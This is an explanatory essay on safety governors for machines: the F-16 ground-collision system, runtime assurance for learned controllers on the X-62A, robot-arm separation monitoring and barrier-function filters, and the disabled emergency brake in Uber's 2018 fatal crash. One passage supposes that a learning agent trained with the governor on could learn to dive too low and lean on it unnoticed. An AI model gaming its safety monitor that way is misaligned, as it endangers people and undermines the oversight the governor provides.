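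Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe what follows, which amounts to a continuous loop:

1. The system uses the aircraft's navigation data to locate it on the map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if an escape manoeuvre began now.
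3. It builds a profile of the highest ground in the area ahead.
4. It compares the predicted path with that profile.
5. If the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

The system can wait so long because of the prediction in step 2. A pilot diving at a target spends most of the dive on course to hit the ground, which is harmless as long as a pull-up would still work. The system also needs to simulate only one future, whereas the Bristol robots simulated about 30.

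Take an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive with its wings level. A 5-g pull gives it about 4 g of upward acceleration after subtracting gravity. It then follows a circular arc with a radius of

200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 metres.

An aircraft levelling out from a 30-degree dive loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres of height. It loses another 200 × sin 30°, or 100 metres, for each second of delay. If it is upside down and needs two seconds to roll upright, the recovery has to start roughly 200 metres higher.

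Earlier warning systems used height above the ground, but the height needed to recover depends heavily on the dive. The table repeats the calculation for three dive angles. Its last column adds 1.5 seconds, the earliest that pilots in flight tests would accept an automatic recovery.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost per second of delay | Greatest height at which pilots would accept a recovery |
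|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 15 m | 35 m | 68 m |
| 30° | 137 m | 100 m | 287 m |
| 60° | 510 m | 173 m | 770 m |

The method slightly overstates the height lost in steep dives. In the 10-degree dive, a recovery triggered at 300 metres would start nearly seven seconds earlier than pilots would accept. In the 60-degree dive, it would start 210 metres too low to clear the ground.

Speed matters even more, because the height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed. In May 2016, a trainee F-16 pilot in Arizona passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. Fighter Sweep reports that the recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, or about 335 metres per second. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that the jet came down to just under 4,400 feet. The recovery therefore used about ten times as much height as the 30-degree example. The trainee told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards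 meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, about waking to the instructor's calls of "recover" and pulling up. By then, the aircraft had started to roll upright.

### A second and a half

The limit of 1.5 seconds came from flight tests in 1997. Pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers tell whether a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Niedober and colleagues report that, for all aircraft, a recovery was acceptable if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just clear the ground.

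This gave the engineers a *nuisance budget*, which has to cover every error in the system. Suppose the map and the navigation data could together make the ground seem 60 metres lower than it is. The system must then start the pull-up 60 metres higher. In the 30-degree dive, that uses 0.6 seconds of the budget. In the 10-degree dive, it uses 1.7 seconds, which is already too much. Low, shallow flying therefore needs the most accurate data, even though it looks like the milder case.

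Program manager Amy Burns told Air Force Magazine that the system activates when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. In the 30-degree dive, this is a margin of 25 to 80 metres.

The team originally planned to let pilots override a recovery at any time, because pilots were adamant about having final authority, but it changed its mind after testing. The engineer Mark Skoog, quoted in a document from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, said that even a slight override in the wrong direction could take the aircraft through its minimum altitude. An override of only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet. In the version in service, pilots can still override the system, switch it off, or strengthen a recovery by pulling harder. One of the first pilots it saved pulled 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot would have alone.

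### Why preventing crashes comes last

The designers ranked three requirements, which Airman Magazine lists in order as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Preventing collisions was the purpose of the whole project, but it ranked below the other two. The first requirement means that the system must never exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in a dangerous situation. The second requires it to stay out of the way during low-level flying, attacks on ground targets, air combat and close formation.

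There are good reasons for this, even though it looks backwards. A sudden pull-up could cause a collision in close formation or ruin the mission during an attack. Pilots can also turn the system off, as they had done with earlier warning systems. Burns said that the F-16 had received six manual warning systems with no change in the accident rate per flight hour. These systems often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and they couldn't help a pilot who was unconscious.

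Suppose a version of Auto GCAS that intervenes readily would prevent 98% of these crashes, but half of all pilots switch it off. It would then prevent only 49%, far fewer than a version that prevents 90% and that everyone leaves on. The engineers did not have to give up much protection in the end, since the Air Force expects the actual system to prevent 98%. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft.

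Shields make the opposite choice, blocking some harmless actions so that no dangerous one gets through. That is easier to justify when the shield is overriding software, which can't get annoyed and turn it off as a pilot might. Unwanted braking causes similar trouble in road vehicles, which also have people in them.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted Auto GCAS. The pilots saw its lack of false alarms as its main advantage. They also liked that it worked reliably in tests and flew the manoeuvre they would have flown themselves. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other as a recovery approaches, so the pull-up didn't surprise them.

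The test pilots interviewed had watched the system work repeatedly, so they had more reason to trust it than most pilots will have. The interviews also can't show how much each factor mattered. But the finding about false alarms fits what pilots did with the six earlier systems, and their behavior is stronger evidence than interviews.

Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them, or use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. If pilots make the governor part of their technique, estimates based on past crashes no longer apply.

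### The record so far

The first version of the system dates from 1984 and measured height with a radar altimeter. Digital maps followed in the early 1990s, but the Air Force didn't start installing the system in operational F-16s in earnest until 2014. A statistical mistake caused part of the delay. When the pilot and physician Pete Mapes reviewed the program in 2003, the accident study left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate rates. After adding the hours, Mapes found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from neither combat nor mechanical failure.

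By the time testing ended in 2010, the system had performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the best-known count of rescues in service, 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). These counts all already exceed an early forecast, reported by Airman Magazine, of 10 lives saved over the F-16's remaining service life.

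Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and sells it, but these rescues are easier to believe than most safety claims because the aircraft record what happened and an unconscious pilot a few seconds from the ground has few other ways to survive. The share of crashes the system prevents in service is harder to estimate, since that requires a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

Figures for unwanted pull-ups are much weaker. Fighter Sweep gives one test-squadron pilot's figure of three per 1,000 flying hours, which is not an official rate but allows a rough comparison. At that rate, 600 F-16s each flying 170 hours a year would have about 300 unwanted pull-ups a year, compared with about one rescue. Even a governor that rarely interferes may be wrong in the great majority of its interventions, because real emergencies are much rarer than ordinary flying. Pilots evidently tolerate this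 when each interruption is short and happens only at the last moment.

Some losses happened because the system arrived too late. Two F-16 pilots died in November and December 2014, just after installation began. A pilot whom Auto GCAS saved that winter knew both of them and wrote that the system might have prevented both crashes. Older F-16s had to wait longer because their flight computers were analogue, with "no software to modify", as Burns put it.

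Other crashes suggest a limit of the design, which depends on knowing the aircraft's position. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot in Michigan was dealing with a GPS fault, flew into cloud, became disoriented and hit the ground without trying to eject. The U.S. Air Force (2021) attributed the crash to the failure to recover from disorientation. Three years later, an F-16 crashed near Kunsan in South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. Neither crash is an established failure of Auto GCAS, but a navigation fault can disorient the pilot and leave the governor without the aircraft's position at the same time, which breaks the assumption that the two fail independently.

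The F-16 version also doesn't act at low speeds, when the aircraft may lack the performance to climb away. The version for the F-35, in service since 2019, can add thrust automatically. The F-22 uses the same recovery manoeuvre but triggers it at a preset altitude, without the terrain map. Israel is buying the collision avoidance system for its F-16s, and Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy will put it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

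### Two governors in one aircraft

The Air Force Research Laboratory also built a governor to prevent mid-air collisions. During training, aircraft exchange data by radio to coordinate which of nine manoeuvres each will perform. One pushes the nose down, seven combine a roll with a pull, and one locks the controls until the danger has passed.

Either governor can cause the kind of collision that the other is meant to prevent. For example, pushing the nose down to miss another aircraft could send the jet into a hillside. The laboratory therefore had to combine the two into a single system that sets priorities between conflicting commands. Engineers who add governors to other machines one at a time, and test each separately, can expect the same problem.

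### From human pilots to learned ones

A monitor and backup that can save an aircraft whose pilot is unconscious can in principle also save one flown by a neural network. ASTM F3269, a standard first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and later extended to others, sets out how to do this for aircraft with a "complex function", such as a learned controller, that developers can't certify by the usual methods. Developers must define the limits of safe behaviour and surround the function with a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery controller. Only these surrounding parts need the level of assurance required for the danger involved. Developers must also show that the switch happens early enough, allowing for delays in sensing and computing.

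In the best-known test of machine-learning pilots in a real fighter, agents flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. The flights began in December 2022 under a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An agent's commands went through the aircraft's research computer, which disconnects if the aircraft exceeds preset limits. A safety pilot then takes over with the ordinary F-16 controls, and can also disconnect the agent by hand. The agents had to follow the same kind of training rules as human pilots, such as keeping a minimum distance from other aircraft.

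In September 2023, an agent flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. DARPA announced in 2024 that the safety pilots hadn't needed to take over during the dogfights. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, a pace that would be reckless without a trusted way to disconnect the new software. Making such rapid changes safe is close to Sha's original aim for Simplex.

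The tests provide little evidence about the agents' safety. Even if all 21 flights had gone without a takeover, the true takeover rate could still be as high as about 13% per flight, at the 95% confidence level. By the same calculation, 1,670 pull-ups without a failure put the failure rate of Auto GCAS below about 0.2%, provided the tests resembled real emergencies. The X-62A also had a human as its last backup, which an uncrewed fighter won't have.

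If an agent replaces the pilot, engineers could let the governor act earlier than 1.5 seconds before the last moment, because an agent can't lose patience and switch it off. But an agent that trains with the governor on may learn to rely on it and dive too low, because the governor always pulls it up. Lyons and colleagues feared this kind of overtrust, but an agent could develop it through trial and error without anyone noticing. Handing back control is also riskier, because an unchanged policy in much the same situation may dive again, whereas a pilot who has just woken up will usually climb. A governor that continuously corrects commands, as some robot arms have, avoids these abrupt handovers.

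The ground is also an unusually easy hazard to monitor, because it stays still and good maps of it exist. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) credits Simplex as a forerunner of its own governor for robot agents, which has to handle a much wider range of problems. In 1,000 simulated trials, this governor stopped 96.2% of unauthorized actions. When conditions changed during an action, the robot still carried on unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the governor.

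## Keeping a robot arm away from people

People move, unlike the ground, so factories traditionally put a fence between workers and robot arms. If a worker and an arm need to share a space, for example to assemble a gearbox together, a governor has to keep the arm away from the worker instead.

One kind of governor is a safety-rated controller, a separate device that slows or stops the arm when someone comes near. Another is a safety filter that can also steer the arm aside. Many such filters use a mathematical tool called a control barrier function.

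### Slowing and stopping

An arm's motion controller works out how each joint should move to do the job. The safety-rated controller, which has no part in this, compares a person's distance from the arm with a limit and overrides the arm's speed when the person is too close. Engineers call this *speed and separation monitoring*. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, assign this monitoring to external observer systems built into the work cell.

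*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. A laser scanner monitors an inner *protective field* around the arm and an outer *warning field*. While both are empty, the arm runs at full speed. When someone enters the warning field, the arm slows in proportion to how close they are to the protective field, and stops if they enter it. If the protective field reaches 1.3 metres from the arm and the warning field 2.3 metres, the arm runs at half speed when a person is 1.8 metres away.

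Such a controller has to be much more reliable than ordinary software. The 2011 edition of the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, generally required "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The 2025 edition sets a minimum level for each safety function, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026).

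### How far away is far enough?

The required distance comes from a formula, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets out along with its terms:

Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

- **Sₕ** is how far the person can move while the system reacts and the arm stops.
- **Sᵣ** is how far the arm moves while the system reacts.
- **Sₛ** is how far the arm moves while it brakes.
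- **C** is how far a body part can reach into the field before the sensor detects it.
- **Z** is the possible error in the measured positions of the person and the arm, which the standard lists as two terms.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, and C and Z add up to 0.2 metres. If the arm brakes evenly, its braking distance is half its speed times its stopping time. The formula gives

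1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres.

The person's own movement accounts for most of the distance, so a shorter stopping time reduces it a lot. At half the speed and with the same braking force, the arm stops in 0.2 seconds, and the distance falls to 0.78 metres. Slowing the arm when someone enters the warning field therefore lets people work closer to it.

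The distance depends heavily on how fast people are assumed to move. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the standard ISO 13855 sets the speed at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand or arm. Using 2 in the example raises the distance to 1.5 metres. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. With that paper's other figures, this gives a distance of about 0.35 metres, compared with 0.53 at the standard's walking speed.

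The reaction time must also be a validated worst case, as *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out. If a computer normally reacts in 0.1 seconds but occasionally needs 0.3, the example has to use 0.3, which adds 0.52 metres. The calculation is even harder for walking robots, because a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and where it is in its stride.

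### What changed in the 2025 rules

The formula used to be in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that supplemented ISO 10218. The second part of the 2025 standard, ISO 10218-2, now includes most of that specification's content. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the formula is now in Annex L, which is *normative*, so anyone claiming to comply with the standard has to follow it.

The standard also adopted *power and force limiting*, which allows contact between the arm and a person if it is gentle enough. An annex lists limits for 29 regions of the body, but they are still guidance rather than requirements. The new edition adds requirements for cybersecurity and protecting safety settings against unauthorized changes. These make it harder to tamper with a governor in the way Vanderelst and Winfield feared.

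ISO (2025) also stopped using the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be shown to be safe for collaboration. The same arm is more dangerous to a worker when it carries a hot metal bolt than when it carries a box of paper tissues. The standard covers workplaces closed to the public, so it doesn't apply to a service robot in a shop or a home.

### Control barrier functions

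A monitor of this kind only changes how fast the arm moves along its planned path. A safety filter can change the direction too.

A control barrier function gives each state a number, *h*, that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. If the arm must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person and the distance between them is *d*, a simple choice is *h* = *d* − 0.5. The filter then limits how quickly *h* may fall:

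d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Here, α is a gain chosen by the designer. The arm can approach quickly while *h* is large, but has to slow down as *h* shrinks. To count as a control barrier function, *h* must leave at least one command that meets this condition in every state. (The general definition replaces α*h* with any suitable increasing function of *h*.)

The filter looks for the command *u* that is closest to the core controller's command, *u*₀:

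minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimization problem that computers can usually solve in milliseconds. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard way to build such a filter.

Suppose a person is standing still 1.5 metres away and the gain is 1 per second. Then *h* is 1 metre, so the arm can approach at up to 1 metre per second. The filter reduces a command of 1.6 metres per second to 1.0 and passes a command of 0.6 unchanged. When the arm is 1 metre from the person, the cap is 0.5 metres per second.

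This keeps the arm in the safe set because the cap shrinks along with the margin. Even if the arm always moves at the cap, *h* decays exponentially, as e^(−α*t*), and never reaches zero. From 1 metre, it falls to 0.37 metres after one second and 0.05 metres after three. If something pushes the arm past the limit, *h* becomes negative and the condition requires it to rise, so the filter moves the arm back out.

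A moving person also changes *h*. The table compares the filter with the ISO formula, solved for the arm's speed using the figures from the earlier example. The formula always uses an approach speed of 1.6 metres per second for the person.

| Distance to person | Fastest approach under the ISO formula | Fastest approach under the filter, person standing still | Filter's requirement, person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
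|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.56 m/s | 1.5 m/s | Back away at 0.1 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.17 m/s | 1.0 m/s | Back away at 0.6 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.72 m/s | 0.5 m/s | Back away at 1.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.18 m/s | 0 m/s | Back away at 1.6 m/s |

The ISO formula is meant to ensure that the arm has stopped before anyone reaches it, but a person may still walk into the stationary arm. The filter in this example has to maintain the distance between them, so a person who keeps walking toward the arm can force it back until it runs out of room.

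### Protecting people from the elbow as well as the hand

Any part of a robot arm can hit someone, so measuring the distance from a single point on it isn't enough. Wilkinson and colleagues at Caltech picked 30 points on a seven-jointed Franka arm so that every part of its surface was within 10 centimetres of one of them. They then enlarged every obstacle in the filter's map by 10 centimetres and proved that if the 30 points stay out of the enlarged obstacles, the whole arm stays out of the real ones.

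Their filter computed a single smooth barrier function for the entire workspace, which they divided into a million small cells. Computing the function took 0.002 seconds on average, and solving the quadratic program took another 0.003 seconds. The filter corrected the arm's commands 50 to 100 times a second.

In one test, an operator tried to steer the arm into boxes and spheres. In another, people moved a second robot arm, with a ball attached, into the first arm's workspace, sometimes pushing it by hand. In the runs the group reports, *h* stayed above zero at every point on the moving parts of the arm. The arm could still do useful work with the filter running, making more than 25 trips back and forth between two points in under four minutes.

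These are good results, but the group doesn't report the total number of trials. The filter got the second arm's position from that arm's own joint sensors, which are much more accurate than a camera watching a person. The experiment therefore tested the filter's decisions more than its ability to perceive danger, much like the Bristol group's hole experiments.

### Where the guarantee fails

The proof that *h* never reaches zero assumes that the arm follows the filter's commands exactly and that the filter's information about the world is accurate. Real arms and sensors fail to meet these assumptions in several ways.

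If the model of an arm's dynamics is wrong, for example because the arm is carrying a heavier load than the model assumes, the arm may respond late or overshoot. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), *h* fell below zero in all three runs of one test on a real humanoid, and the simplified shapes that the filter used for the robot's hand and the obstacle overlapped by up to 8 centimetres. With a well-tuned term that adds extra caution, the hand avoided the obstacle every time.

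**Late sensing.** A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 16 centimetres in 0.1 seconds, so a reading that old can be off by almost a third of the example's 0.5-metre limit. Slow computing has the same effect. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), the quadratic program took about 0.5 milliseconds on average and at most 2.49, but filtering and sending a command took up to 22.2 milliseconds in total, slightly more than the 20 milliseconds available in each cycle.

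**Motor limits.** An arm approaching at the cap has to brake at α times its speed. With a gain of 1 and a speed of 1 metre per second, that is only 1 metre per second squared. With a gain of 4, the filter wouldn't reduce a commanded speed of 1.6 metres per second until the arm was 0.9 metres from the person, and would then require braking at 6.4 metres per second squared. An arm that can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared would take 0.51 metres to stop, ending up 11 centimetres past the distance limit. A designer can prevent this by choosing a lower gain or building the braking limit into *h*, but both make the arm slow down earlier.

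**Conflicting constraints.** If a person approaches from the front and there is a wall behind the arm, there may be no command that avoids both. The quadratic program then has no solution. Engineers often let the program break a constraint slightly, with a large penalty for doing so, which always produces an answer but weakens the guarantee. The base of the arm can't move, so no command can protect someone who walks into it.

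The filter can leave the arm deadlocked. Suppose a person stands directly between the arm and its target bin. The core controller keeps commanding the arm to go straight ahead, and the filter keeps reducing that command, so the arm creeps up to the 0.5-metre limit and stays there. Every filtered command is safe, but the arm never reaches the bin, because the filter only finds the nearest safe command at each moment and doesn't plan a way round.

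A filter also protects only against dangers that someone has defined. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that a physical safety filter can't infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous.

### Building the ISO rule into a filter

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its filter predicts how the arm and the person would move if the arm had to stop. It assumes that the arm would continue at its present speed for a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and then brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, while the person's acceleration stayed the same. The filter finds the smallest distance between the arm and the person during the stop and subtracts 0.25 metres to get *h*. It repeats this calculation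 500 times a second.

The group compared an external monitor with two versions of the filter, using the same recorded human movements and the same pick-and-place job. The results are for 15,000 seconds of simulation:

| Governor | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| External speed monitor | 41 | 100% |
| Filter, free to leave the path | 994 | 63% |
| Filter, kept close to the path | 789 | 93% |

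The first filter was the fastest, but it missed over a third of its waypoints and sometimes swerved into the operator's workspace. The second could also slow the arm down along its path, and it limited how far the arm could stray. On a real UR10e arm, the second filter's average path error was 1.1 centimetres, compared with 2.3 for the first.

The external monitor did poorly partly because it used less information than the filters. It assumed that the person was always approaching at 1.6 metres per second, so it stopped the arm whenever they were within 0.49 metres, even if they were standing still or walking away. The filters used the person's measured movements. A monitor with the same information would probably have completed more than 41 laps, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the barrier function.

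The safety results are also less clear than the productivity results. In the real-world test, *h* became negative when the person moved quickly towards the arm, and the arm sometimes kept moving towards them because it couldn't reverse at once. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the 0.25-metre margin to deal with this. They give no collision rate.

The program that computed the commands missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes. When it did, the arm repeated its previous command. When the constraints left no safe command, the arm braked as hard as it could. These are sensible fallbacks, but the filter ran in Python on an ordinary computer, which falls well short of a safety-rated controller.

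A factory could keep a safety-rated monitor as a backup and run the filter inside it. But if the monitor still had to treat everyone as walking towards the arm, it would stop the arm as often as before, and most of the filter's advantage would disappear. To keep that advantage, the factory would need certified sensors that measure how people are moving. Parma and colleagues report that such sensors are starting to reach the market.

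### Looking further ahead

A *predictive safety filter* plans a short series of commands instead of one. It checks that each predicted state is safe, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again from the new state. This can avoid some deadlocks. In *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025), an operator steered a humanoid towards a gap that was too narrow for it to walk through facing forwards. The filter planned a turn, and the robot went through sideways.

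A plan that is safe for its whole length can still lead to a crash. Suppose an arm moves at 1.5 metres per second towards an obstacle 0.5 metres away and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.45 metres to stop. If the filter plans only 0.2 seconds ahead, it may let the arm continue at full speed, since the arm will cover only 0.3 metres in that time. But the arm will then be 0.2 metres from the obstacle, too close to stop.

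*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by requiring every plan to end inside the safe set. The paper proves that a controller that starts with a safe plan will always have another one, because it can finish the old plan and then stay in the safe set. In the example, this rule would reject the plan to continue at full speed.

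They tested this in simulation and on a real Flexiv arm that had to carry a load past obstacles. Their controller kept to the safety limits better than both a filter that reacted only to the present situation and a controller that planned ahead without the rule about the end state. The proof doesn't fully cover the real arm, because it assumes the controller has the exact safe set. The real controller used a neural network's estimate, since exact methods become impractical for systems with more than about six variables and this arm has 14.

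Longer plans take longer to compute. In *Shield-Loco* (2026), a filter for a four-legged robot interfered less when it planned eight steps ahead instead of six, but each plan took about 400 milliseconds instead of 200. A separate controller kept the robot balanced while the filter computed each plan. A 400-millisecond delay would be more serious next to a person, who can walk 0.64 metres in that time.

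*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) takes a simpler approach for arms that learn from human demonstrations. A thousand times a second, its filter takes the next piece of the planned movement, adds a braking movement along the same path, and checks the result against everywhere that people or objects could have moved by then. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last braking movement that passed. The filter therefore always has a backup ready, much like the F-16's pull-up, but it never steers the arm off its planned path.

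They compared the new filter with a control barrier function on three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle. The learned policy succeeded in 91% of runs with no filter. The success rate fell to 4% with the barrier function. With the new filter, it was 69% when the filter had to prevent all contact and 72% when it allowed gentle contact. Nearly all of the loss from 91% came from the way the new system turns the policy's actions into smooth movements, since the success rate was 70% even with the safety checks turned off.

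The barrier function did so badly because it pushed the arm into positions that weren't in the demonstrations, and the policy hadn't been trained to continue from there. Parma and colleagues' arm followed a fixed path, so it could return to that path after moving aside. Steering around people can therefore make a conventionally programmed arm much more productive but ruin the performance of one trained on demonstrations.

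Römer and colleagues also used their filter on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and fed someone with a fork. They report 37% better task success than with filters that steer the arm away. The handover and the feeding required contact, so the filter limited the arm's kinetic energy to a level that wouldn't hurt anyone.

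## The disabled emergency brake in Uber's test car

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental self-driving software was in control, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was a Volvo XC90, which comes with automatic emergency braking. This governor has its own sensors and brakes when a crash is close and the driver hasn't reacted. It worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took over.

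The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
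|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other", and the predicted path between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
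| 1.5 | 44 mph | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | The delay ends. The software sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

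Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the delay began. If a crash was still avoidable after the delay, the software braked up to its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact.

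Removing the delay alone would have changed little. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Under Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. Even if the software had started braking at once, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. (These are rough figures that ignore any delay in the brakes.)

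The design therefore depended on the operator, who was streaming a video on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely checked the in-car camera footage. People are also very poor at monitoring a system that seldom fails, so even a careful operator would have been a weak substitute for an automatic brake.

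### Two systems and one set of brakes

Volvo and Uber gave investigators two reasons for switching off the factory system. Uber's added radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. Uber had earlier said it switched the system off to reduce "the potential for erratic behavior", according to Fortune's report on the board's preliminary findings (2018).

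A rule that the car obeys whichever system commands more braking would have helped in Tempe, but it would also let a false alarm from either system stop the car in fast traffic. Nor does the rule settle what to do when one system commands braking and the other commands steering. Tyres have limited grip, and any grip a car uses for turning is unavailable for stopping (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, 2019).

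This conflict could have arisen in Tempe. In Volvo's later simulations, the factory system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. At that point in the actual crash, Uber's software was still planning to steer around Herzberg, a plan that failed 0.2 seconds later. Giving the software priority would have wasted that time, so the brake should have had priority here. In another case, though, braking could spoil a swerve that would have worked.

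Uber had solved the problem by the time it resumed road tests in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking on. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that Uber and Volvo had agreed which brake command takes priority when two conflict, depending on the circumstances. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, to make it less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

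### Would the factory brake have worked?

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, changing Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. In 17 of them, the factory system avoided the collision, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

The Volvo system braked only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of the Volvo system's advantage came from braking hard immediately. On that road, the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. The car was still about 22 metres away when Uber's software began its delay.

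The simulations are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated braking also exceeded the system's specifications, which covered pedestrians at car speeds up to 43 mph and a maximum speed reduction of 28 mph. Slowing from 44 mph to under 10 is a reduction of more than 34 mph.

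Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. These outside tests make it likely that the factory brake would at least have made the crash much less severe, but the figure of 17 out of 20 comes only from Volvo.

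After running its own simulation, Uber reported that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

### Separate sensors and separate judgement

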